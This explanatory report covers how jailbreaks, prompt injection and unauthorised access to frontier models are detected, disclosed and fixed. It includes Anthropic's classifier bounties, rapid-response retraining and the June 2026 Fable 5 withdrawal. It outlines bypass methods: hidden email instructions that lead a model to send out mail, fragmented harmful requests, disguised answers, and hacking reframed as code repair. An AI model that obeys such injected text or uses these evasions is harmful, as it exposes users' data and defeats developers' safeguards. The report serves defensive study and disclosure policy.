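# Jailbreaks and unauthorised access to frontier language models: how breaches are detected, disclosed and responded to

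## What counts as a breach of a language model, and who can notice one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or commands to other software by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, usually called frontier models. Most users never have a copy of the model and instead send requests over the internet to a data centre where it runs. The developer decides who may send requests and which requests the model should refuse.

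Many of the refusals concern serious harm. Anthropic's July 2026 description of the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 lists the computer-security work that the model should never do, from writing ransomware to sabotaging power and water systems. Developers also try to stop their models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. A breach happens when someone gets a model to do what its developer forbids, or gains access to the model, its accounts or its weights without permission. Break-ins that AI models themselves commit against other organisations are a different kind of event. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, similarly distinguishes misuse by people from unauthorised actions by the model.

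### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer at a software firm asks a hosted model to read the day's customer emails and fix the bug the customers complain about.

The request arrives with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The servers can check the key but not who is using it, so at this point they can't distinguish a thief who has copied it from the programmer, or someone who opened an account under a false name from any other new customer. The firm is billed for the thief's usage. It may also lose data, because some providers, such as OpenAI, keep files uploaded through the API until the customer deletes them or they expire.

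Next, a safety classifier (a smaller AI system) reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the request passes, the model answers or refuses, as its developer trained it to, and a classifier checks the answer too. The arrangement varies between products. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Developers use several layers because they don't expect any single one to stop every harmful request.

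A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards and produces something the developer meant to block. Its severity depends largely on how much it unblocks. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A prompt that gets past the classifier only for these requests gives an attacker almost nothing. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a class of them.

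People can disagree about whether a breach took place. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of getting Fable 5 to give information on explosives and other sensitive subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. The hacker also released what looked like the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Anthropic does not count that as a breach either, and publishes such prompts itself. A developer has an obvious interest in a narrow definition, but this one is defensible, because a model that recites textbook chemistry after some odd prompting has not made anyone more able to build a weapon.

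The model now opens the mailbox through a connected tool to do the job the programmer gave it. One of the emails may contain an instruction, which the programmer never sees, to send the other emails to an outside address. If the model obeys, this is prompt injection, even though the key was valid and the programmer's request was innocent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C traced the weakness to how these models work. A model receives the programmer's words and the email's words as one stream of text and predicts what follows, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. At worst, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the connected tools would allow.

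By default, OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier results from its API for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company keeps them for at least 30 days for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic does this because, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, so a system that judges each exchange alone and then discards it will miss the pattern. For example, someone who trains a rival model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, can use questions that each look like a student's homework, so only their volume and pattern reveal the copying.

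A model's weights are stored as files. Anyone who steals them can run the model without a key, classifier or logs, and can train the refusals out of the copy. An intruder who can write to the storage could instead replace the weights, and customers would be talking to a model the developer did not make. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) among the precautions for GPT-6 Astra.

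| Kind of breach | Where it happens | Loss | Who is placed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Classifiers and trained refusals | Control of behaviour | Developer or cloud host, from flags and logs; outside researchers and government testers, by finding the technique themselves |
| Prompt injection | Material that connected tools bring in | User data, control of the model's actions | Customer, from records of tool use; outside researchers |
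| Stolen or fraudulent account | Account and API key | Money, sometimes stored data | Customer, from the bill; developer or host, from odd traffic |
| Copying through outputs | Ordinary answers, across many requests | Part of the model's abilities | Developer or host, from logs |
| Theft of weights | Storage | The model itself | Developer or host; a government or journalist, if a copy surfaces |
| Replacement of weights | Storage | Control of the model for all its users | Developer or host, by checking the files; customers, if behaviour changes |

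### Who can see what

The table groups "developer or host" together, but they can be different companies. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, which may then hold the evidence of a breach. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts.

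The records that the host keeps have changed quickly. As of April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated process in which no person read customers' prompts and AWS did not store them. AWS might share anonymised classifier statistics with the developer. By October, AWS was keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, with an exception for some eligible customers, and its staff could review whatever the classifiers flagged. It still did not share the stored material with the developer. An attacker who split a job between Anthropic's own service and Bedrock would leave some of the evidence with Anthropic and some with AWS.

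Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud on similar terms. OpenAI does not see the prompts, and Microsoft employees do any human review. But according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, which is weaker evidence than formal documentation, Anthropic itself runs the Claude models that Microsoft sells through the same cloud.

Some customers, especially banks and law firms, do not want anyone else to hold their prompts. Developers have offered them zero data retention, under which real-time checks still run but nobody can review the traffic later. Anthropic's planned compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, and send flags to the customer's staff, with no need for review by Anthropic staff. The customer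 then has to recognise the breach and act on it.

Customers were often already well placed to notice that their keys had been stolen, because they pay the bill. They can also buy software that detects unusual use. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes a system that learns how much text each user and account normally sends to and receives from a model. It raises an alert when use rises above that level and other signals are also unusual. A thief who stays within the normal range would be much harder to detect this way.

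Outsiders see less, though they have found a good deal. A researcher with an ordinary account can prove that a jailbreak exists but cannot tell how many other people have used it. Government testers sometimes have more access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received versions of OpenAI's models without the usual refusals, along with the safety monitor's reasoning, and found more than a dozen weaknesses. Journalists cannot see the logs and depend on public posts or sources.

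### How companies handle ordinary software flaws

Once someone notices a flaw in ordinary software, they can follow a settled routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix, and the two publish on an agreed date. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recounts that CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has brokered such arrangements since 1988. The centre can bring in several vendors when one flaw affects them all.

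Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws that its models find in other people's software, sets vendors a 90-day limit for anything the company reports before the end of 2026. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or as soon as a patch is out. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

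A published flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone who runs the software can tell which problem a patch fixes. Vendors can qualify to issue numbers for their own products, and OpenAI has done so. Under the policy that OpenAI (2025) published, the company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the finder to keep the flaw confidential until it is fixed, and often reserves a number early. It generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, which makes some sense because users have nothing to install. As a result, a flaw in a hosted service such as ChatGPT can appear and be fixed without being listed in the catalogue.

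OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the policy and asks people to report them through other channels. The catalogue's own rules do not clearly call for this exclusion. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid refusing a number merely because the technology is AI. Their definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also behaviour that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which arguably includes jailbreaks. But the rules advise against numbering attacks that merely evade detection, unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern, and getting past a classifier looks a lot like evading detection.

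NVIDIA argues that vulnerability identifiers usually shouldn't be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the software around them. This reasoning fits a prompt injection that succeeds because an application gave the model too much access, but it does little to address a jailbreak that needs only a chat window.

### Patching code and retraining a safeguard

The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection illustrates the difference. In this old attack on websites, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Programmers prevent this by writing the query so that it marks the form's contents as data, which the database cannot then treat as commands. They can point to the faulty line and to the line that replaced it.

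A language model has no such line. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and he warns against filters for known bad phrases because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly. He recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code, for example by denying a model privileged tools while it reads email from strangers. Most of his reasoning about wording also applies to jailbreaks, because trained refusals and classifiers are learned tendencies that no one can test against every possible request.

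Developers therefore report their fixes as rates. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in earlier tests, classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company chose its own attacks, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. Outside tests also show that some attacks still get through. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that all the leading systems AISI tested were vulnerable to some form of bypass.

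A low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it appears to if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.956ⁿ, which passes one half at the sixteenth attempt. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true number of attempts needed could be well above or below sixteen. But repeated failures show up in the developer's logs, and a developer that reads them can close the account before the sixteenth attempt. Much of the value of a classifier that misses some attacks therefore depends on someone reviewing the attempts it blocks.

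Blocking a jailbreak can also disrupt legitimate use, which a patch for a database flaw rarely does. Anthropic acknowledged that its new Fable 5 classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The first classifiers in the earlier tests added about four refusals per thousand harmless queries, and a later design reduced that to about 0.5 per thousand. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A developer can nearly always block more attacks by accepting more false positives, so whether it considers a jailbreak fixed depends partly on how much it is willing to inconvenience legitimate users.

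OpenAI's products have needed both kinds of remediation. According to Burges Salmon's summary, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with a hijack of the agent could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. AISI found safeguard weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which led to repeated rounds of testing and changes to the product, how its rules were enforced and how its classifiers were trained.

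Software patches can also fail, and the CVE rules provide for fixes that leave part of a weakness in place. But jailbreaks differ enough from software flaws that companies have built separate channels for reporting them, and these are much less developed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws and directs jailbreaks to a separate safety address. The company's paid programme for jailbreaks requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, according to its help pages. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty for AI flaws, as SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 in *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Smaller companies often have no reporting channel at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18%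 explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI.

Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who find and report jailbreaks themselves, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Their complaint about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models is harder to answer, because the non-disclosure agreements do not clearly allow a finder to warn the other companies, and jailbreaks have had no established broker like CERT/CC. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released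 FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's own process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

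## Jailbreaks found by outside researchers

An outsider who finds a jailbreak can submit it to a paid test, publish it, or tell the developer privately and keep the method secret. Paid tests have the fullest public record, largely because Anthropic has published the results of several. Most of what follows about them is therefore Anthropic's own account.

### Paid tests of Anthropic's classifiers

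The tests concerned safety classifiers that Anthropic trains from a written list of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that staff first write a "constitution", which sets out in plain language what the classifiers should allow and block. Anthropic's blog post about the same research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not mustard gas.

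A language model without the usual refusals then writes many requests in each category and answers them. Other software translates and rewords these examples or disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

The company trains two classifiers on this material, along with harmless queries to reduce false positives. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Users see the text as it appears, so the system cuts the answer off when the estimate crosses a threshold.

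For the first test Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen partly for their experience and ethical judgement. About 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

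Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants filed 113 reports, and none contained even half of an unguarded model's detail on all ten questions. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about the hours participants had worked. Its headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate from usage logs. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

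The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A filter that strict would stop many jailbreaks but also a great deal of legitimate work, and Anthropic could not have sold a product that used it. The testers also had little reason to seek more detail once an answer had half as much as the unguarded model's, since that was enough for payment. However, the grading probably overstated some testers' success. Software scored each answer by counting the relevant facts in it, and several of the best reports scored well because testers had drawn out very long answers or reworded the question until it was nearly harmless.

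One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from a software bug, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic could fix it like any other bug.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. The classifiers held for five days, and then four entrants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another entry borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of one answer. Anthropic had promised prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 but paid the four a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same figures,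 but HackerOne was Anthropic's partner in the challenge, so it is not an independent source.

Anthropic argues that real attackers would find it harder than the entrants did. An automated grader immediately told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas normally it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them. Both points seem partly right, but the entrants had only a week, and a determined criminal group could spend much longer.

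### Why the tests looked for universal jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because, they argue, a would-be weapon maker without expert training would have many questions, would need detailed and correct answers to nearly all of them, and could not tell when an answer was wrong. In a simple model, they gave this attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

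This calculation treats the steps as independent, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. It probably overstates how well the safeguards work, because a technique that works on one question is more likely than average to work on the next, and an attacker who fails can try again.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by the goal. He thought that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The private bounty did pay for partial results, and most of the $95,000 went to them. But Anthropic has since moved further from Willison's view by raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks in its later bounties and cutting them for narrower ones.

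Anthropic's priority makes sense for chemical and biological weapons, since a few isolated answers would not help a novice much. It fits computer hacking less well, because one working exploit for a widely used program could do a lot of damage even if the same jailbreak failed on every other request.

### The 2026 successor

Further paid testing showed that the first design was weaker than the private bounty had suggested. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in a version of that design. The researchers count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find.

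The attacks that worked fell into two classes. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through harmless material and had the model put it together. In the other, the model answered in a disguised form that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. These attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers found this difference worrying because it suggests that someone could develop a jailbreak that weakens the model even less.

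The main fix was to have one classifier read the answer together with the request. This "exchange classifier" increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by 50%, so the team added a linear probe to screen traffic first. The probe uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing each token. It multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe requires almost no extra compute.

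In the final design, the probe runs on every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The figures below are from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Refusals in live traffic |
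|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final design uses less computing power. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

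The drop in refusals, which Anthropic's announcement puts at 87%, is harder to judge. The original figure of 0.38% represents about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their version of the first design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%. Measured from that rate, the drop is about a third.

The evidence that the final design is more robust is also somewhat weak. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not unblock all eight questions. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If finds are independent, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The test conditions also changed. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample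 questions with marking schemes, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. The final design is probably stronger, but it's hard to say by how much.

According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but expert testers outside the bounty did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's failure to find one for the final design is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

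### Learning from a single jailbreak

If some jailbreaks will always get through, a developer can still try to learn quickly from each one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response*, after attackers had publicly broken several new defences within hours of their release.

Suppose a developer spots one successful jailbreak in its logs. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then makes up to 1,000 attempts to apply the same trick to many other harmful requests. The developer mixes these variants with harmless queries and retrains the classifier that screens incoming requests. It then adjusts the threshold so that the classifier refuses about as often as it did before.

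The researchers tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three models, GPT-4o and two small models with downloadable weights. After seeing one example of each kind, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. When the researchers altered the attacks in ways the classifier had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%.

The generated variants accounted for much of the gain. Attacks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants. Four other methods did less well overall. One of them, in which a model writes text-matching rules, stopped familiar attacks well but did much worse against altered versions.

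These results depend on favourable assumptions. The method works only if someone notices the jailbreak, and it is of little use if a single answer can cause serious harm before anyone reacts. The researchers chose the variations of each attack in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defence adapted might design something to get round it. They did not test how well a classifier retrained on one kind of jailbreak would block an entirely different kind.

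There is still little evidence of how well rapid response works in real products. The public challenge of February 2025 could have tested this, but Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged. The closest to a field test is the classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June 2026. The company's figure of over 99% blocked refers to the technique that Amazon reported, and the 2024 experiments also had their best results on known techniques. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes a different defence, repeats the common objection that filters trained on limited data struggle with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The objection appears in its review of earlier work, and the paper does not test rapid response.

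### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A timeline in ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Faces Jailbreak Claims and Security Concerns* (2026) dates news of Pliny the Liberator's claim to have broken the model to the next day, and reports of a leaked system prompt to June 11. Pliny described using several AI agents together, and screenshots covered hacking, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny considered a model "liberated" if it gave useful answers on subjects it should avoid.

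Anthropic disputed Pliny's evidence and whether it amounted to a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers and that the others contained only general information available elsewhere. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which Anthropic called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic's strongest protections are separate classifiers, which keep working even when someone has talked the model out of a refusal. The company also said that a review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

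Outsiders can check very little of this. A screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer, which matters for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifiers block. It also doesn't show how many attempts failed first. Anthropic could answer both questions from its logs, but it is a party to the dispute. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) noted that the company had not confirmed that the system prompt was genuine.

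Some commentators accepted the claim anyway. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in a short post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. One of his readers doubted that the bypass mattered much, since most users lack Pliny's experience and collection of tricks.

Anthropic hasn't always used the strict definition that it applied to Pliny. In a post of July 1, Anthropic (2026) described jailbreaks as "techniques that bypass a model’s safeguards". A model's trained refusals are one of those safeguards, so if the screenshots of Fable 5 are genuine, Pliny produced a jailbreak in this broader sense, though probably a minor one. Nothing in the public evidence meets the June definition, which requires meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

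In its launch post, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing its safeguards against hacking. An outside partner sent harmful hacking requests both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The partner's test used single requests, so it provides little evidence about longer attacks such as the one Pliny described.

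In an internal Anthropic test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The company wrote that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks, which implies that some succeeded on the simple ones.

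The launch post also disclosed that the UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Quartz (2026) gave a more favourable account, reporting on Anthropic's word that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours on the models without finding a universal jailbreak. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because the 1,000 hours cover only the bounty and AISI had not finished its jailbreak. But AISI's partial success after so little time is more informative than the total hours.

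Willison (2026) wondered in June whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attack that researchers described in 2023, in which software searches for text that unlocks many forbidden requests at once. Sharma and colleagues list this among the attacks that their output classifier mitigates. The classifier reads the model's answer, so it can still catch harmful content if strange text in the request confuses the model.

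### Private reports and the terms for finders

Anthropic disclosed that AISI had found a partial jailbreak, but not the method, and still launched the model. It wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Even less is public about the universal jailbreaks in Cunningham and colleagues' footnote, which omits how many there were and who found them.

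Publishing a working jailbreak lets anyone use it until the developer retrains its classifiers, and readers may be able to adapt it afterwards. Withholding the method avoids this, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. If a researcher announces a secret jailbreak for every leading model, outsiders have even less evidence than they had with Pliny's screenshots. Only the developers or a tester with access, such as AISI, can confirm that it works. Outsiders also have to rely on the developer's own account, or such a tester's, of whether the technique has been blocked.

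Companies differ in how they treat people who report jailbreaks to them. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks, and its top reward rose from $15,000 in the first private bounty to between $25,000 and $35,000 in the tests of the later designs. For the later tests, it also asked participants to document how they developed each attack and added terms on how it stores and uses their data. Google's AI bounty and OpenAI's vulnerability policy exclude jailbreaks, so a researcher whose technique works on all three companies' models has to deal with three separate procedures.

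Joining a bounty also gives a researcher permission to attack the system. Someone who jailbreaks a product from an ordinary account has to rely on what the developer's terms and disclosure policy allow. The public challenge of February 2025 fell between these two cases, because Anthropic invited people it had not vetted and asked them to follow its disclosure policy.

Confidentiality agreements may also keep a researcher who finds a jailbreak from warning other companies, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this silence could be harmful. If one example is enough to block most attacks of the same kind, sharing it privately with every affected developer would take little effort and could protect all of their users.

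## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 and the model's withdrawal in June 2026

Pliny's screenshots did not interrupt the sale of Fable 5. But in the same week, researchers at Amazon privately reported a way round the model's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic then withdrew the model from all customers for almost three weeks.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It made Fable 5 available to everyone but gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix software flaws. In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards, and it set the safeguards to err on the side of blocking. Forrester's *How Fable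 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards would pass requests to the older Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions.

The government knew the release was coming, according to accounts from Anthropic's side. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. In a Reuters story, which the newspaper Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

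Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Officials were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. A couple of weeks before the Amazon report, the White House had threatened export controls over a foreign customer, according to Axios' *They screwed us*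 (2026).

### Amazon's findings and how they reached the government

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. It has not published its researchers' paper. The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the paper and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

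In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code that they had planted flaws in. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they presented the work as ordinary repair. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

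Anthropic's description changed slightly. On June 12 it mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. That code may be one of the scripts that Moussouris described. Programmers often check a repair by attacking the flaw and confirming that the attack no longer works, so code that a defender uses as a test can also give an attacker a starting point.

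Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, though the exact date is not public. News organisations differ on how the government learned of the finding. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, repeats a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on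 the model.

Amazon has not confirmed any of this. A spokesperson said only that governments often consult the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. It is unclear whether Amazon wanted the government to act or merely answered a question.

Whichever version is right, the finding reached senior officials within two days of the launch. Coordinated disclosure would normally have given Anthropic weeks to respond first. Amazon did tell Anthropic, but nobody had agreed how long the company would have to respond or who else should know in the meantime.

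### The order of June 12

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". An administration official said the talks had started early that day and gone on for hours. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

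Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its story, published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), notes that he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

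The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) inferred that it was probably an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence. The department had regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China, but none was nearly as broad. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the laws behind it were not written for publicly accessible AI systems, especially ones that people use only over the internet.

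The export control makes more sense as a response to foreign access than as a remedy for a jailbreak. An American criminal could still have used the technique, and the order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners already used with fewer safeguards. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had reached Mythos. Nolan notes that the evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

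Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, also played down Amazon's role in testimony to Congress in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. He acknowledged other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, but said the law did not require them to. The Amazon report probably explains the order's timing better than its scope.

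### Whether Anthropic refused to act

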